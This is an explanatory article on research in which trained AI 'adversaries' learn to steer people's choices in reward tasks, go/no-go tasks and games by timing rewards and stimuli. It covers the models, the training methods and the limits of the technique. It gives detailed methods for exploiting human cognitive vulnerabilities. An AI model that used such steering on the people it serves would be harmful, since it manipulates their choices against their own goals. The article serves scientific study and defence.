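# How AI systems exploit weaknesses in human choice and response inhibition

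## The experiments and the ideas behind them

Since 2019, several research groups have built computer programs that change what people choose, or make people act when they should hold back, by controlling little more than the timing of rewards or the order of stimuli. The work combines psychology, which has studied for more than a century how rewards affect behaviour, with machine learning, which supplied a way to train programs to steer people.

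In the best-known of these experiments, a participant makes a hundred choices between a left and a right square on a screen, trying to earn as much money as possible. Clicking a square reveals either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, a hidden program decides whether each square would pay. The participant then sees the result only for the square they clicked, which psychologists call partial feedback.

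Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained such a program to make people click one particular square, the target. They call the program an adversary, though they note that the same method can serve friendly purposes. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply reward only the target. The 157 online workers who faced it still chose the target on 70 percent of trials on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. This percentage, called the target share, is the usual measure of success in these experiments.

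### Regularities that an opponent can use

This kind of effect depends on a cognitive vulnerability, which is a pattern in a person's learning, attention or control that another party can predict and use against the person's goal.

Predictable play does harm only when the opponent can exploit it. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) mentions macaques that played the game against a computer choosing at random and came to show the same hand more than 90 percent of the time. This did not hurt their results, since every hand does equally well against a random opponent. In the paper's own experiment, volunteers played 300 rounds against a small neural network that learned as it played. It predicted each next hand from both sides' last two moves and adjusted itself after every round. The 298 players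 whom the researchers judged to be engaged finished with an average of 15.4 more losses than wins, but the standard deviation was 28.1, so many of them must have come out ahead.

Such an opponent can exploit win-stay-lose-switch, the habit of repeating a choice that has just worked and dropping one that has just failed. The habit is a decent way to learn about the world, and Arai and colleagues describe it as an approximation to Bayesian learning, the statistically ideal way of revising beliefs. A fishing spot that gave fish yesterday probably holds fish today, because the fish are not trying to predict where the angler will go. In a contest, though, the same habit lets an opponent predict the next move. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* points out more generally that any predictable change of hand after a win, a loss or a draw leaves a player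 potentially exploitable.

People also react faster and more accurately to a stimulus that continues a recent run than to one that breaks it, even when the order is random. *Sequential effects* examines the idea that this comes from mechanisms people need in natural environments, where the statistics do change. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* offers a different explanation: people choose rationally with limited mental resources, and precise beliefs require more of those resources than rough ones. The disagreement hardly matters to someone who controls the order of the stimuli, because on either explanation the response depends predictably on what came just before.

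In the two-square task, someone who clicks only the target collects its 25 rewards, which is also what someone clicking at random can expect. Steering can still reduce a person's winnings by keeping them away from the other square when it pays. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), a program steered people about as strongly as the 2020 adversary had. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, against 24.6 for everyone else. The difference is only about three cents, but cents were what participants were trying to collect. People who keep exploring may also differ from the rest in other ways.

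### Choice architecture and choice engineering

The economist Richard Thaler coined the term choice architecture for using behavioural findings to nudge people's choices without changing the objective value of the options. It relies on qualitative psychological principles. A canteen manager who moves the fruit to eye level expects more people to take it but has no model that predicts how many more. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) asked whether quantitative models could do better, and defined choice engineering as using such models to shape choice. With a model of how people choose, a designer can calculate the size of an effect before trying it on anyone.

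Their illustration starts from the Law of Effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated in the early days of research on animal learning. Under this law, responses "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become more likely to recur. If rewards are unlimited, the designer can simply reward every choice of the target option and no choice of the other. But if each option must carry a reward on exactly 25 of 100 trials, the designer has to decide which trials, and the Law of Effect is too vague to help. A choice architect might add the principle that first impressions weigh heavily, and put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end.

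A choice engineer approaches the same problem by searching among the roughly 6 × 10^46 lists that satisfy the rule, using a model of the chooser to predict each list's target share. Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a type of simulated learner explained below. The architect's list produced a target share of 55 percent. The engineer's list produced 64 percent when it was based on the correct model of the learner, but only 53 percent when it was based on a different one. The engineer's advantage therefore depends on having the right model, and nobody knows the right model for real people.

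Choice architecture may have little effect outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which, after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Their own program moved choices by 1.16 standard deviations. This comparison overstates the program's advantage, because people in the two-option task have little at stake and almost nothing except the rewards to guide them, while a person deciding about a pension or a meal has habits, preferences and other information.

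Designers can also target response inhibition rather than a preference. Response inhibition is the ability to hold back a prepared or habitual action, such as pressing a key one has already pressed a hundred times. *The role of cognitive control affects memory encoding* distinguishes it from interference inhibition, which people need to ignore competing information, as when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A common test of response inhibition is the go/no-go task, in which people press a key for a common stimulus and must not press it for a rare one. As *Large-scale functional neural network correlates of response inhibition* explains, frequent go trials strengthen an automatic tendency to respond. An adversary in this task assigns no rewards and decides only when the rare stimuli appear. It looks for weaknesses in people's control over their responses, whereas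 the two-square task tests how they learn.

### How a simple learner chooses

The simulated learner in Dan and Loewenstein's comparison comes from reinforcement learning. In psychology, the term refers to the way rewards and punishments change how likely a behaviour is, while in computer science it refers to a family of methods that train a program by scoring what it does. The experiment of Dezfouli and colleagues involves both kinds, because the person learns from smiling faces and the adversary had earlier learned from a score that went up whenever a simulated person picked the target.

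Q-learning is the standard simple model. The learner keeps one number for each option, its Q-value, which estimates the reward to expect from that option. After each choice the estimate for the chosen option moves part of the way towards what happened:

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the outcome, 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a sad one. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, the gap between the outcome and the expectation. The learning rate a, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much of that gap the learner closes in one step. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out the same update under its older name in psychology, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and combine it with a rule for turning values into choices. This is the softmax rule:

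P(left) = exp(β × Q(left)) / [exp(β × Q(left)) + exp(β × Q(right))]

The inverse temperature, β, measures how closely choices follow the values. At β = 0 the learner picks at random, and as β grows it chooses the option with the higher value more often.

A single trial can show the effect of partial feedback. Suppose a learner with a = 0.3 and β = 3 starts with both values at zero, and is therefore equally likely to click either square. Both squares carry a reward on this trial, and the learner clicks left. A smiling face appears, and Q(left) becomes 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. The learner does not see that the right square also carried a reward, so there is no r to put into the formula and Q(right) stays at 0. On the next trial the probability of clicking left is exp(0.9) / [exp(0.9) + exp(0)], or 2.46 / 3.46, which is 71 percent. If the learner had seen both outcomes, both values would have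 risen to 0.3 and the probability would have stayed at 50 percent. The program has also used up one of the 25 rewards it must place on the right square, without the learner knowing.

The standard rule thus leaves estimates for unchosen options unchanged, an assumption that *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* states explicitly. Some versions relax it. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested Q-learning models on people, and the best of these models lets the values of unchosen options drift back towards their starting level. This forgetting can erode an earlier estimate of the right square's value, but a reward that nobody saw still cannot add to that value.

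Q-learning describes people's choices fairly well, based on a study by Eckstein and colleagues. They collected choices from 862 people in a task with four options and tested how often models could predict the next choice of unseen participants. Their best Q-learning model was right 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A recurrent neural network was right 68.3 percent of the time.

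### Recurrent networks and adversarial examples

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal state, a set of numbers that summarises the earlier steps. On each trial it takes in the person's last choice and its outcome, updates the state, and produces a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network's connections until those probabilities fit people's actual choices, so the researcher does not have to guess people's learning rule in advance.

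Such networks can be very small. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of individual animals and humans better than classical models did. Unless the researchers pooled data from many subjects, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from a single subject to outperform the classical models. A hundred clicks from one person are too few, but Dezfouli and colleagues pooled data by fitting one network to many people's choices at once.

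How well an adversary can steer choices depends on the kind of model it trains against. Dezfouli and colleagues tested two adversaries on a network fitted to human choices. The network chose the target option 58.1 percent of the time when the adversary had trained against Q-learners, and 76.4 percent of the time when it had trained against the network itself. Both figures come from simulation, and real people were somewhat harder to steer than the network.

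The word "adversarial" comes from research on image recognition. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong. In early demonstrations by Szegedy and colleagues, changes too slight for the human eye made a network misclassify a picture. Dezfouli and colleagues applied the idea to people, with a sequence of rewards as the crafted input and a person's choices as the output that goes wrong. The parallel is loose in one respect, because the rewards themselves are visible: participants see every smiling face they earn. They don't see the rule behind the faces or whether the other square would have earned one.

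### The line of work since 2019

The research began with a 2019 article in which Dan and Loewenstein invited anyone, trained in the field or not, to submit a way of placing rewards, so that models and rules of thumb could be compared on real people. A year later Dezfouli and colleagues used the same task, fitted their network to the choices of 484 people from the contest's published data, and added a go/no-go task and a game of trust. In 2025 Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who had entered the contest, reported that two versions of their hand-written algorithm finished ahead of all other entries, with an average target share of 69.8 percent. The algorithm is based on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns, and it counts as choice architecture because it contains no model that predicts effect sizes. It did about as well as the trained adversary of 2020, although the two were never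 tested in the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the steering needs machine learning. The 2026 work turns to defence. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fit four-unit recurrent networks to records of people's choices and look for shifts in the fitted behaviour that could reveal a reward schedule designed to steer people.

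## How a choice-engineering task is set up

The two-square task follows rules that Dan and Loewenstein wrote for their 2019 competition. Before each of the 100 trials, the reward schedule assigns a one-cent reward to the target, the other option, both, or neither. The participant sees only the result of the option they pick. Over the 100 trials, each option must be assigned exactly 25 rewards.

The program must set the rewards for both options before the participant clicks. Setting them afterwards would make the task much easier, because the program could assign rewards to the other option only on trials when the participant had just clicked the target. Anyone who clicked the target at least 25 times would then never find a reward on the other option.

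The equal budget makes the task a test of timing. Each option carries 25 rewards, so neither is the better one to stick to. If the designer could reward only the target, the task would merely show that people prefer rewarded options. Dan and Loewenstein compare the designer to a seminar organiser who knows which guest lecturers are interesting and has to spread them over the term so that students keep coming. The competition's organisers chose 25 because, in their simulations, a number of about that size gave a schedule built on the right model of the chooser the best chance of winning.

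Anyone can check a finished schedule against the budget by counting, but a program that makes up its schedule during the session needs a rule to stay within the budget. Under the rule Dezfouli and colleagues used, an option gets no more rewards once it has had 25. If it is still short by as many rewards as there are trials left, it gets one on every remaining trial. For example, an option with 18 rewards after trial 93 gets one on each of the last seven trials. A designer who keeps delaying the other option's rewards therefore ends up with a stretch in which every click on that option is rewarded.

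### Searching for a static schedule

A static schedule is a list that the designer completes before the session and uses unchanged for every participant. For each of the two options, the designer independently picks 25 of the 100 trials. There are about 2.4 × 10^23 ways to make each pick, which gives the 6 × 10^46 possible lists mentioned earlier. A computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 2 × 10^30 years to check them all.

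The designer therefore needs a model of the chooser and a way to search through possible lists. To score a list, the designer uses the model to simulate a learner going through the 100 trials and counts how often the learner picks the target. Since the learner's choices are partly random, the designer repeats this many times and takes the average. One simple way to search is to move a single reward to a different trial, score the list again, and keep the change if the average has risen. The designer doesn't need human participants until the search is over.

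Using the correct model of their Q-learner, Dan and Loewenstein found a list that beat the intuitive schedule by 64 percent to 55. The intuitive schedule put the target's rewards on the first 25 trials and the other option's on the last 25. The Q-learning formula helps to explain why this does so little. By trial 25, the learner from the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 3, values the target at nearly 1 and clicks it about 95 percent of the time. After that, the target is no longer rewarded. Each unrewarded click cuts its value by 30 percent, and after five of them the probability of clicking it again falls to about 62 percent. By trial 76, when the other option starts to give a reward on every trial, the learner has almost no preference left, and it moves to that option as quickly as it had moved to the target. The effects of the first and last 25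 trials nearly cancel out, so the target gains only the few extra clicks it gets while its value is falling.

### Dynamic schedules

A dynamic schedule responds to the participant. In the competition, a dynamic entry was a program that took the history of choices and rewards and returned the assignments for the next trial. Dan and Loewenstein trained a deep neural network to do this against their Q-learner and reached a target share of 70 percent, six percentage points above the best static list.

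A static list cannot take into account differences between people or the randomness in their choices. A list that suits a fast learner may not suit a slow one, and even two identical learners soon have different histories because their choices are partly random. A program that tracks the choices can adjust to both.

The chance that a participant finds a reward on the other option is the chance that they click that option on that trial. If a program places 25 rewards there when this chance is 5 percent, the participant will find about one, compared with 12 or 13 when the chance is 50 percent. Someone writing a static list has to guess in advance how likely the participant will be to click that option on each trial.

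A dynamic program could also ignore the participant and work through a fixed list, so the best dynamic schedule cannot do worse than the best static one, provided that the designer has the right model. Dan and Loewenstein's 53 percent list was based on the wrong model, CATIE. A dynamic schedule that they optimised for CATIE reached only 52 percent on the Q-learner, so responding to choices did not help. Similarly, an adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer a network fitted to human choices achieved only 55.2 percent against Q-learners.

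### CATIE, a model of people who look for patterns

Plonsky and Erev presented CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration) in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017). Trend is a response to rising or falling payoffs, inertia is the tendency to repeat the last choice, and exploration is trying an option regardless of its past payoffs.

The contingent average is the biggest departure from Q-learning. A Q-learner values an option by a running average of its outcomes, weighted toward recent ones. A learner that uses contingent averages values the option by its outcomes on past occasions that resembled the present one. Suppose someone has clicked the target six times and got a win, loss, loss, win, loss, and loss. The Q-learner from the earlier example now values the target at about 0.20, after two drops in a row. The other learner looks for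 the last time two losses followed a win, finds that a win came next, and clicks the target again. A schedule tuned to one of these learners won't necessarily work on the other.

The evidence behind CATIE includes what Plonsky and Erev call the wavy recency effect, which appears when people choose repeatedly between options. After a risky option yields a rare reward, people are fairly likely to choose it again on the next trial. The probability falls to its lowest point on the trial after that, then climbs for about 15 trials before it declines again. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes a similar wave, with the low point three trials after the rare outcome and the peak 11 to 16 trials after it.

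Simple Q-learning cannot produce such a wave, because a reward's influence on an option's value shrinks with every later update. A reward received k updates ago has a weight of a(1 − a)^k in the option's present value, where a is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight is 0.3 at first, then 0.21, then 0.147.

Plonsky and Erev attribute the wave to people's efforts to find patterns, combined with two other habits. People are more likely to change what they are doing after a surprising outcome. They also avoid an option that has hurt them, and so never find out whether it has improved, which is called the hot stove effect. The hot stove effect depends on feedback. Rare losses produced a wave when people saw the outcomes of both options, but not when they saw only the outcome of their own choice, as they do in the two-square task.

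CATIE outperformed the leading models on data from a 2010 prediction tournament. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* reports that CATIE explains the same findings as an earlier model while assuming less working memory. The paper also describes another possible cause of the wave, called expectation matching. People who know that an outcome occurs on seven trials in ten tend to predict it about seven times in ten, although predicting it every time would earn more. CATIE may therefore predict choices well but be wrong about their causes.

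### How the competition compared the entries

The Choice Engineering Competition had a static track for lists and a dynamic track for programs. Teams could be any size, but each person could be first author of only one entry per track. Entrants had to explain their designs and state whether they had used a quantitative model or qualitative principles. If too many entries arrived, the organisers planned to screen them using these explanations and to keep a variety of approaches.

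The organisers also gave entrants data for tuning their models. *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* describes how they tested 400 people on 20 randomly generated schedules that obeyed the budget, with 20 people on each. Another 100 people did a task in which one option paid on 33 trials and the other on 17. This schedule broke the competition's rules, but it showed how people learn when one option pays more often.

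This account of the human testing comes from Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who were entrants, rather than from the organisers. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward they found, so a typical participant earned about 65 or 70 cents. The organisers assigned them to schedules at random. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues give the total number of participants as 3,521 in one place and 3,259 in another. The smaller figure matches the number of people who faced entries other than the team's own algorithm.

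Thousands of participants were needed because people respond very differently to the same schedule. The entrants' own algorithm had an effect of 19.8 percentage points, or 1.16 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between participants. For a ten-point gap between two schedules to be twice its standard error, each schedule needs about 23 participants. A two-point gap needs about 580 per schedule to meet the same threshold.

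An equal split would waste many of these people on schedules that are obviously poor. The organisers therefore chose successive rejects, a method from *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* by Audibert, Bubeck and Munos. It divides testing into phases, one fewer than the number of entries. In each phase, every remaining entry gets the same number of new participants. The entry with the lowest average so far is dropped at the end of the phase, and the last one left wins.

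A formula fixes the length of the phases in advance. With K entries and n participants in total, each entry that is still in the running at the end of phase k has been tested on

n_k = (n − K) / [L × (K + 1 − k)]

participants, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. Take four entries and 400 participants. L is then about 1.58, and the first entry to drop out has had 63 participants, the second 84, and the two finalists 126 each. An equal split would have given every entry 100. The method therefore moves people from the easy comparisons to the close one at the end. Audibert and colleagues proved that the probability of picking the wrong winner falls exponentially as the number of participants grows, and that hardly any method could make it fall much faster.

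Successive rejects is designed to find the best entry, and it measures the others less well. An entry that happens to get unresponsive participants in the first phase is eliminated with a low average, and no later participants can correct it. The averages of entries eliminated early therefore come from fewer people and will tend to be somewhat too low.

### Baselines and control groups

Researchers usually compare the target share with 50 percent, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their human result. Their two-square task had no control group that received rewards at random, but they did compare their go/no-go adversary with a random order of stimuli.

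A 50 percent baseline can be misleading because people may favour one side of a screen for reasons unrelated to rewards. Suppose participants click the left square 55 percent of the time without any attempt to influence them. If the target is always on the left, comparing the result with 50 percent will overstate the reward schedule's effect by five percentage points. If the target is on the left for half of the participants and on the right for the rest, the preference averages out and the baseline is 50 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues fixed the target side before the experiment began, and give the left square as their example.

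People also tend to repeat whichever side they chose last. Models of learning sometimes include a separate term for this, which *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* calls side stickiness. Stickiness can prolong the effect of a few early rewards, though unlike a fixed preference, it does not favour left or right in advance. A high target share may then partly reflect repetition rather than a belief that the target is more rewarding. This distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know how the steering works, but not to someone who only wants to steer people.

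A concurrent control group would solve most of these problems. The researchers would recruit everyone at the same time and randomly assign some of them to schedules with 25 randomly timed rewards on each side. The difference between the groups would measure what the designed timing adds. The 400 people in the calibration data are a rough substitute, but they took part before the competition, and the workers available on such a site change over time. The organisers used 20 random schedules, which helps because any single one could favour the target by chance.

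If one schedule outperforms another in the same track, that is good evidence that it works better, even if 50 percent is the wrong baseline, because any habit of clicking left should affect all randomly assigned groups about equally. Comparisons across the tracks are less reliable, because the organisers planned the tracks as two separate contests and the participants may have differed.

Some participants may not have been trying. A worker who clicks the same square 100 times loses little and counts as either fully steered or fully resistant. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their main results did not change significantly when they excluded people who chose one side on more than 95 percent of trials.

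The stakes were tiny for everyone, since finding 30 rewards instead of 25 was worth only five cents more. But people can respond to rewards even when little or no money is at stake. *Using deep learning to predict human decisions* analysed 965 people who played 150 rounds of a four-option task for points, with no bonus for doing well. Models that assume people seek reward still fitted their choices well, although according to the paper the lack of a bonus may have made those choices noisier. Larger stakes could make people easier or harder to steer. They might reduce noise, which would make steering easier because random clicks pull the target share towards 50 percent. But people with real money at risk might also check the neglected option more often and find the rewards hidden there.

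### Steering as a test of models

Dan and Loewenstein also wanted the competition to test theories of choice. Researchers usually judge a model by how much of the variation in people's choices it accounts for, but a more complicated model can nearly always account for more, and there is no agreed way to correct for this. Researchers also tend to test models under a narrow range of conditions. The competition avoids the first problem by scoring every model, however complex, on the target share its schedule achieves. It eases the second because an optimised schedule is likely to expose people to reward sequences that no ordinary experiment would include.

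*A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reported on three earlier contests that tested models by prediction. A model can do well in such a contest if it predicts choices accurately in the situations the organisers select, but to steer people it must also predict accurately in the situations its own schedule creates. Dezfouli and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for their own method, because a network fitted to people who were not being steered may predict badly once an adversary puts people in new situations.

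The simulated results from 2019 all assume that the chooser is a Q-learner, so they show what a designer with a perfect model of the chooser could gain. Real people are not Q-learners, which is why the recurrent network of Eckstein and colleagues could predict them better than a Q-learning model could. The match between the 70 percent in Dan and Loewenstein's simulation and the 70 percent that Dezfouli and colleagues measured in people is therefore a coincidence.

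Successful steering is also stronger evidence about a model than failed steering. If a schedule computed from a model moves people about as far as the model predicted, the model has probably captured something real about how they choose. If the schedule fails, the model may be wrong, or the model may be right and the designer may have missed the best of the 6 × 10^46 possible schedules. An algorithm with no quantitative model won the competition, which is evidence against the entered models as they were used, but a better model or a better search might still have won.

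## How an AI system learns to steer a person

A designer who does not know how people choose can fit a neural network to their choices, then train a second program to exploit that network. Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversary this way. They first fitted a small recurrent network, the learner model, to the behaviour of people nobody was trying to steer. They then stopped updating the learner model and trained the adversary against it by trial and error. Finally, the adversary set the rewards or stimuli for real people. In the two-square task, the learner model also kept track of what each person had done.

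### Fitting the learner model

Before each choice, the learner model receives the person's previous action and the reward that followed it. In the go/no-go task it also receives the current stimulus, but in the two-square task the screen looks the same every time, so the model uses only past clicks and rewards. These inputs update the model's internal state, and a softmax layer converts that state into the probability that the person will take each possible action. The state consists of one number for each of the model's gated recurrent units. These units learn how much of their old content to keep and how much to overwrite, so an early reward can affect the model's predictions for many trials.

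Training adjusts the network's weights, written Θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

Here aₙₜ is the action that person n took on trial t, and πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability that the network assigned to that action beforehand. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of everyone's choices. An action that was assigned a probability of 90 percent adds 0.11 to the sum, while one assigned 10 percent adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most. The two-square data contain 48,400 choices by 484 people. A network that always assigned 50 percent to each action would score about 33,500, and a fitted network is only useful if it scores lower.

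Dezfouli and colleagues tried networks with 3, 5, 8 and 10 cells and chose between them by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted the network to nine of them, measured its predictions on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. For human choices, they settled on ten cells in the two-square task, eight in the go/no-go task and three in the trust game. They used the same procedure to decide when to stop training. In the two-square task, they stopped after 1,100 steps with human data and after 46,700 with data from simulated Q-learners. Human choices are noisier and differ more from person to person, so longer training would probably have fitted the network to the quirks of particular participants.

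The researchers checked the method on Q-learners, whose learning rule they knew. They fitted a network to the choices of 1,000 Q-learners and trained an adversary on the network alone. The adversary got the network to choose the target option 73.8 percent of the time, and actual Q-learners 73.4 percent. Dan and Loewenstein had reached 70 percent using the Q-learning formula. So for a simple learner, an adversary can learn to steer from a network fitted to behaviour, without knowing the learning rule.

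### The adversary's decision problem

In the second stage, the researchers froze the network's weights and let the adversary practise on it. They treated the adversary's task as a Markov decision process, a standard description of problems in which each decision affects the ones that follow. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In the two-square task, the process has these parts:

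- The state is (x, p, t, n₁, n₂). Here x is the learner model's internal state, p its probabilities of clicking each square, t the trial number, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards already assigned to the target and to the other square.
- The adversary has four actions: it can assign a reward to the target only, to the other square only, to both, or to neither.
- The adversary's own reward is 1 if the learner model clicks the target and 0 if it does not.
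- To reach the next state, the learner model clicks a square with probabilities p, receives the outcome for that square only, and updates x.

The adversary's goal is to maximise its expected total reward over the 100 trials, which equals the expected target share in percent. It does not need a list of past clicks, because they can affect the learner model's later clicks only through x. x also determines the probabilities p, but the researchers found it faster to supply them than to make the adversary compute them.

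The decision process is exact for the network but only approximate for people, because someone may remember an early run of rewards that is not reflected in x.

The task enforces the budget of 25 rewards per square, overriding the adversary's choice when necessary, so the designer does not have to program the adversary to plan around it. Because the state includes the trial number and both counts, the adversary can learn from experience that wasting rewards early leads to fewer target clicks later.

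The person clicks before seeing the outcome, so the adversary's assignment on a trial can affect only later clicks. It does so by changing what the person learns and how many rewards remain. Planning ahead therefore matters, because all four actions would be equally good for an adversary optimized only for the current trial.

### Training by trial and error

For the two-square task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary with the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network computes the Q-values. The simple learner described earlier keeps one Q-value for each square, but the adversary's state can take far too many values for a table. The adversary's Q-values estimate all the points it can still collect in the session, whereas the simple learner's estimate only the next reward from a square.

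After a simulated trial, training moves the Q-value of the action just taken towards

r + max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the point earned on that trial, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the four actions a′ available there. (Many versions also give distant rewards slightly less weight.) Through repeated updates of this kind, the consequences of a reward on trial 10 for clicks on trial 40 gradually show up in the value of assigning that reward.

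The adversary also has to try actions that do not yet look best. The version used on people picked an action at random on 10 percent of training trials. The algorithm stored up to 400,000 simulated trials so that it could learn from the same trial many times.

This process needs far more practice than people could provide. Just choosing the best adversary took 324,000 simulated sessions, because the researchers tested 18 combinations of training settings at nine points during training and ran 2,000 sessions for each test. At about 65 cents per participant, running them with people would have cost more than $200,000. The researchers also mention the delay in waiting for people to respond. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) likewise used simulated players to train its program because training it on people would have taken too much time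 and money.

Another advantage of a learner model is that designers can reuse it. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same model to train two adversaries for the trust game, one to maximise its own earnings and one to make both players' earnings equal. They only had to change the adversary's reward.

### Using the adversary on a person

In the third stage, a person makes the choices instead of the learner model. Each time the person clicks a square, the learner model receives the click and its outcome and updates its state as if it had made the choice. The adversary then uses the new state to assign the next pair of rewards.

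Neither program's weights change during the session. The adversary adapts to each person only through the network's internal state, which consists of ten numbers in the two-square task. Different clicks leave the network in different states, so the adversary can respond differently to each person. It needs only the clicks and rewards of the current session, not information about the person's age, personality or past behaviour.

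For the two-square task and the trust game, the programs ran on a server that exchanged messages with the participant's browser after each choice. The go/no-go task moved too quickly for this, so its adversary ran inside the browser.

### Adversaries that do not watch the person

The two-square adversary is closed-loop because it uses the person's past actions. For the go/no-go task, the researchers built an open-loop adversary, which receives only the trial number and how many stimuli of each kind it has already used. It returns the probability that the next stimulus will be a go. The session has 350 trials, and 90 percent must be go trials, so the adversary has 35 no-go trials to place.

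Training still depends on the learner model, because the adversary receives a reward when the simulated person makes an error, but the designer can discard the model after training. The adversary follows the same policy for everyone, but participants see different sequences because it draws each stimulus at random from its probabilities. If it had always picked the more likely stimulus, every participant would have seen the same list, as with a static schedule.

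Dezfouli and colleagues trained this adversary with advantage actor-critic (A2C) because the task was longer. The method trains two networks together. The "actor" gives a probability for each possible stimulus, and the "critic" estimates how many points will follow from the current state. The "advantage" is the actual result minus the critic's estimate. Training makes the actor's recent choices more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The researchers also added a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the adversary would not settle on one pattern before trying others.

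An open-loop adversary is easier to use because it needs no information from the participant. But it can exploit only weaknesses that many people share at the same point in the task, and it cannot adapt when someone responds unexpectedly.

### Where the learner model can go wrong

The adversary creates sessions unlike the ordinary ones the learner model was trained on. For example, it might open with eight rewards in a row on the target. If 25 rewards fall at random among 100 trials, the chance of such a run anywhere in the list is less than one in 1,800. The competition's 20 random schedules contain only 40 such lists, one for each square in each schedule, so they almost certainly include no run of that length. The learner model will still predict what a person would do after eight straight rewards, but it will be extrapolating from shorter runs and may be wrong. Statisticians call this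 mismatch between the training situations and those met later covariate shift, a form of distribution shift, and they call the resulting mistakes extrapolation errors.

Training the adversary makes the problem worse because the training process searches for whatever scores best on the network. Suppose two schedules would both produce a target share of 65 percent in people. If the network predicts 64 percent for one and 75 percent for the other, training will favour the second because of the network's mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same problem in a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, in which a program learned to play a game inside a neural network's imitation of that game. Such a program can easily find a strategy that works in the imitation but fails in the real game, usually by reaching situations unlike those in the training data.

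Results from simulation are therefore likely to be too optimistic. The two-square adversary achieved 76.4 percent against its network but 70 percent against people. Extrapolation errors could explain the gap, but Dezfouli and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who faced the adversary. The gap was only 0.4 points with Q-learners, but in that case the same simple algorithm, with the same parameters, both generated the training data and faced the adversary.

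Such a model may underestimate how well people adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, asked people to predict a series of 50 coin-like outcomes in each session. They fitted a seven-unit recurrent network to the predictions, then searched for a new series on which the network would do worst compared with an ideal learner. On each new series, people did better than the network had predicted, because they had strategies that the earlier tasks had not called for. If the same applies to rewards, a learner model fitted to ordinary schedules will sometimes miss people's ability to adapt to strange ones, and so overestimate how far an adversary can steer them.

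### Keeping the adversary close to the data

Dezfouli and colleagues limited the problem by using a network with few cells, which is less able to learn accidental patterns that lead to wild predictions in situations the data do not cover. But this approach does not stop the adversary from reaching those situations.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proposes a more direct remedy for programs that learn from a fixed set of records. It keeps the program close to the states and actions in those records, where its estimates of value are reliable. The method trains a second model to generate actions that are likely to appear in the records, and the program chooses among them.

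In the two-square task, restricting single actions would achieve little, because random schedules with a 25 percent chance of reward on each side often produce all four assignments. Even the rarest, a reward on both squares, comes up on about 6 percent of trials. Only the sequences of assignments become unusual, so the designer would have to restrict which sequences the adversary creates. But an adversary limited to ordinary-looking schedules may have no more effect than an ordinary schedule.

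An AI system can also learn directly from the records, without a learner model, which researchers call batch or offline reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used this method to steer people in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their program was trained on recordings of pairs of people to get a human partner to play better.

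The program could learn to influence its partner even if the recordings contained no successful attempts at influence. In one recording, a player might put a plate on the counter. In another, a player might pick up a plate that happened to be nearby and start serving. The program could combine the two to infer that putting a plate next to its partner would probably get the partner to serve. To guard against extrapolation errors, the training method lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings do not support, but the program can still combine familiar actions in new ways.

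Hong and colleagues also gave their program an estimate of the partner's current strategy, which plays a similar role to the learner model's internal state. To get its partner to use tomatoes, the program can block the way to the onions until the partner stops going for them, then stop blocking. Without the estimate, it could not detect when the partner had changed strategy.

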